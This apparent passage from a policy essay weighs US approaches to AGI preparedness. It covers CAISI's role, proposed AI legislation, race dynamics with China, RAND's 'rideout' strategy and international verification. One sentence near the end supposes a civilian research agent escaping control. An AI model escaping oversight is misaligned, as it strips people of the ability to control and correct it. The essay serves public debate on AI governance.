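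Recent proposals in Washington show how this could happen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

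However, monitoring can also shrink, and neither BIS nor CAISI gained power steadily. President Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS had finished its reporting rule, and CAISI has stopped publishing its safety findings.

The America First Policy Institute replies, more surprisingly, that monitoring can help a government remove rules. It argues that a small office tracking the growth of AI could have foreseen the industry's electricity shortage years earlier, giving officials time to relax the rules holding back new supply. The example benefits from hindsight, because the institute chose a trend that continued. But it still gives opponents of regulation a good reason to want better information.

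The institute also wants Congress to define CAISI's mission in law, keep companies' reports to it voluntary and bar it from work on diversity, equity and inclusion. A law would restrain officials better than a policy memo, though a new Congress could amend it. The ban could do harm if officials applied it to tests for unfair treatment, since an agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims needs to know whether the AI wrongly rejects some groups more often than others.

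### Could planning for AGI start a race?

A government that announces an AGI plan signals to its rivals that it takes AGI seriously. Even if nobody wants a race, the rivals may conclude that the government expects a decisive advantage and speed up their own work, which then seems to confirm that there was a race.

Negele and colleagues cite critics who fear such a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add that Chinese officials talk more about economic benefits than about winning a race. Speakers at the Capitol forum warned against treating competition with China as a simple or symmetric race, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). In the Two Moonshots games that Predd and colleagues ran, fear of falling behind China had a similar effect on some players.

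Experts disagree about whether speed makes an AI race more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security, and that these shortcuts become more dangerous as AI improves.

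Kreps's case depends on transparency, which countries are unlikely to offer while they think the winner will gain a lasting advantage. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND explains that a state might attack a rival's AI facilities because it feared the rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if that was technically impossible. James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming attack reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power, but his argument would help only if leaders believed it.

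Governments can reduce the danger by choosing measures that threaten nobody. Backup power for hospitals gives China no reason to hurry, and a shared channel for reporting incidents might reassure it. But a secret military data centre with 100,000 chips could look like a bid for superiority, whatever its builders intended.

RAND researchers have turned this idea into a strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive, or "ride out", a first strike, so each had less reason to attack first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow AI down. *Promoting Stability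 on the Path to Superintelligence*, by their colleague Mazarr, puts more weight on restraint and reassurance between rivals, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Surviving missiles can deter an attack, but a country whose data centres survive may still have lost the lead it was trying to protect. Some defences could also alarm a rival, because software that finds weaknesses in an enemy's AI agent may help its owner attack.

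### Where the camps overlap

The America First Policy Institute and AGI Rideout have very different aims, but both call for the US government to prepare while companies continue to build more capable AI. The institute wants CAISI to collect voluntary, confidential reports from companies and send national security leaders a quarterly account of international competition. Such reports would also help a government following the strategy in AGI Rideout, because it would need to know what it might have to withstand.

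The two strategies would use the information for different purposes. The institute wants the United States to win the AI race, and describes federal adoption of AI as a way to become more "lethal". Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is a serious danger to national security. If both received a report that China was six months from a breakthrough, someone at the institute might ask for more chips, while Frelinger and Mueller would presumably ask first whether American infrastructure could survive a crisis.

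They might also design CAISI differently. The institute wants CAISI to evaluate models, help companies with their problems and act as their "front door" for requests such as deregulation. An office with all three jobs could find it hard to publish a damaging result about a company it was helping. The institute also wants CAISI to oppose foreign rules that hurt American companies, including the EU AI Act, so European governments could not assume that a stronger CAISI would be an ally.

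Cooperation is easier on narrow tasks. In November 2026, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen. Lau and colleagues report that it will act as a rapid-response group after an AI failure, using its members' contacts to find out what happened and inform Congress. Its members can do this without agreeing on when AGI will come. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope for a deeper agreement. They argue that nobody will enjoy AI's benefits unless people keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to build institutions that protect that control. Most camps could accept both goals and still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

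### Is preparation without limits too little?

A government with good tests might discover that a model is dangerous and have no power to delay its release. It might rehearse for an attack by AI agents while companies build more capable agents faster than it can update its plans. People who want binding limits therefore see preparedness as a poor substitute for addressing the cause of the danger, and one that lets politicians appear to be acting.

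*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, gives this objection unusual weight because its signatories work at frontier AI companies. They also ask for preparation, but the kind meant to make a slowdown possible, whereas a hospital plan only helps people cope without one.

Supporters of the cheaper measures can reply that limits on AI depend on them. A rule against letting AI run its own research beyond some point requires testers who can recognise that point, and an agreement with China requires some way to check Chinese data centres. Without these capabilities, a government might restrict harmless work and miss a dangerous project.

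The reply shows that tracking has to start early, but it doesn't show that tracking is enough. In the invented regret table, cheap preparation still led to more regret than a heavy commitment when AI progressed fast. If the signatories are right about the pace, a government without the authority to stop the problem could still be measuring it when the time to act runs out.

International limits would also be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards that distinguish military systems from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and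 rich markets. But the members would be writing rules that could exclude their competitors. Telling military AI from civilian AI would also do little to stop a civilian research agent from escaping.

A legislature can prepare for limits on AI releases before it agrees to impose them. It could draft a law specifying which independently confirmed test result would let an official delay a release, for how long, and which court could overturn the decision. Drafting the law would cost little more than running a few crisis games. Passing it would be much harder. Opponents of regulation would see it as the control they feared, and some supporters of slower AI development would object that it did nothing until a test produced a dangerous result.
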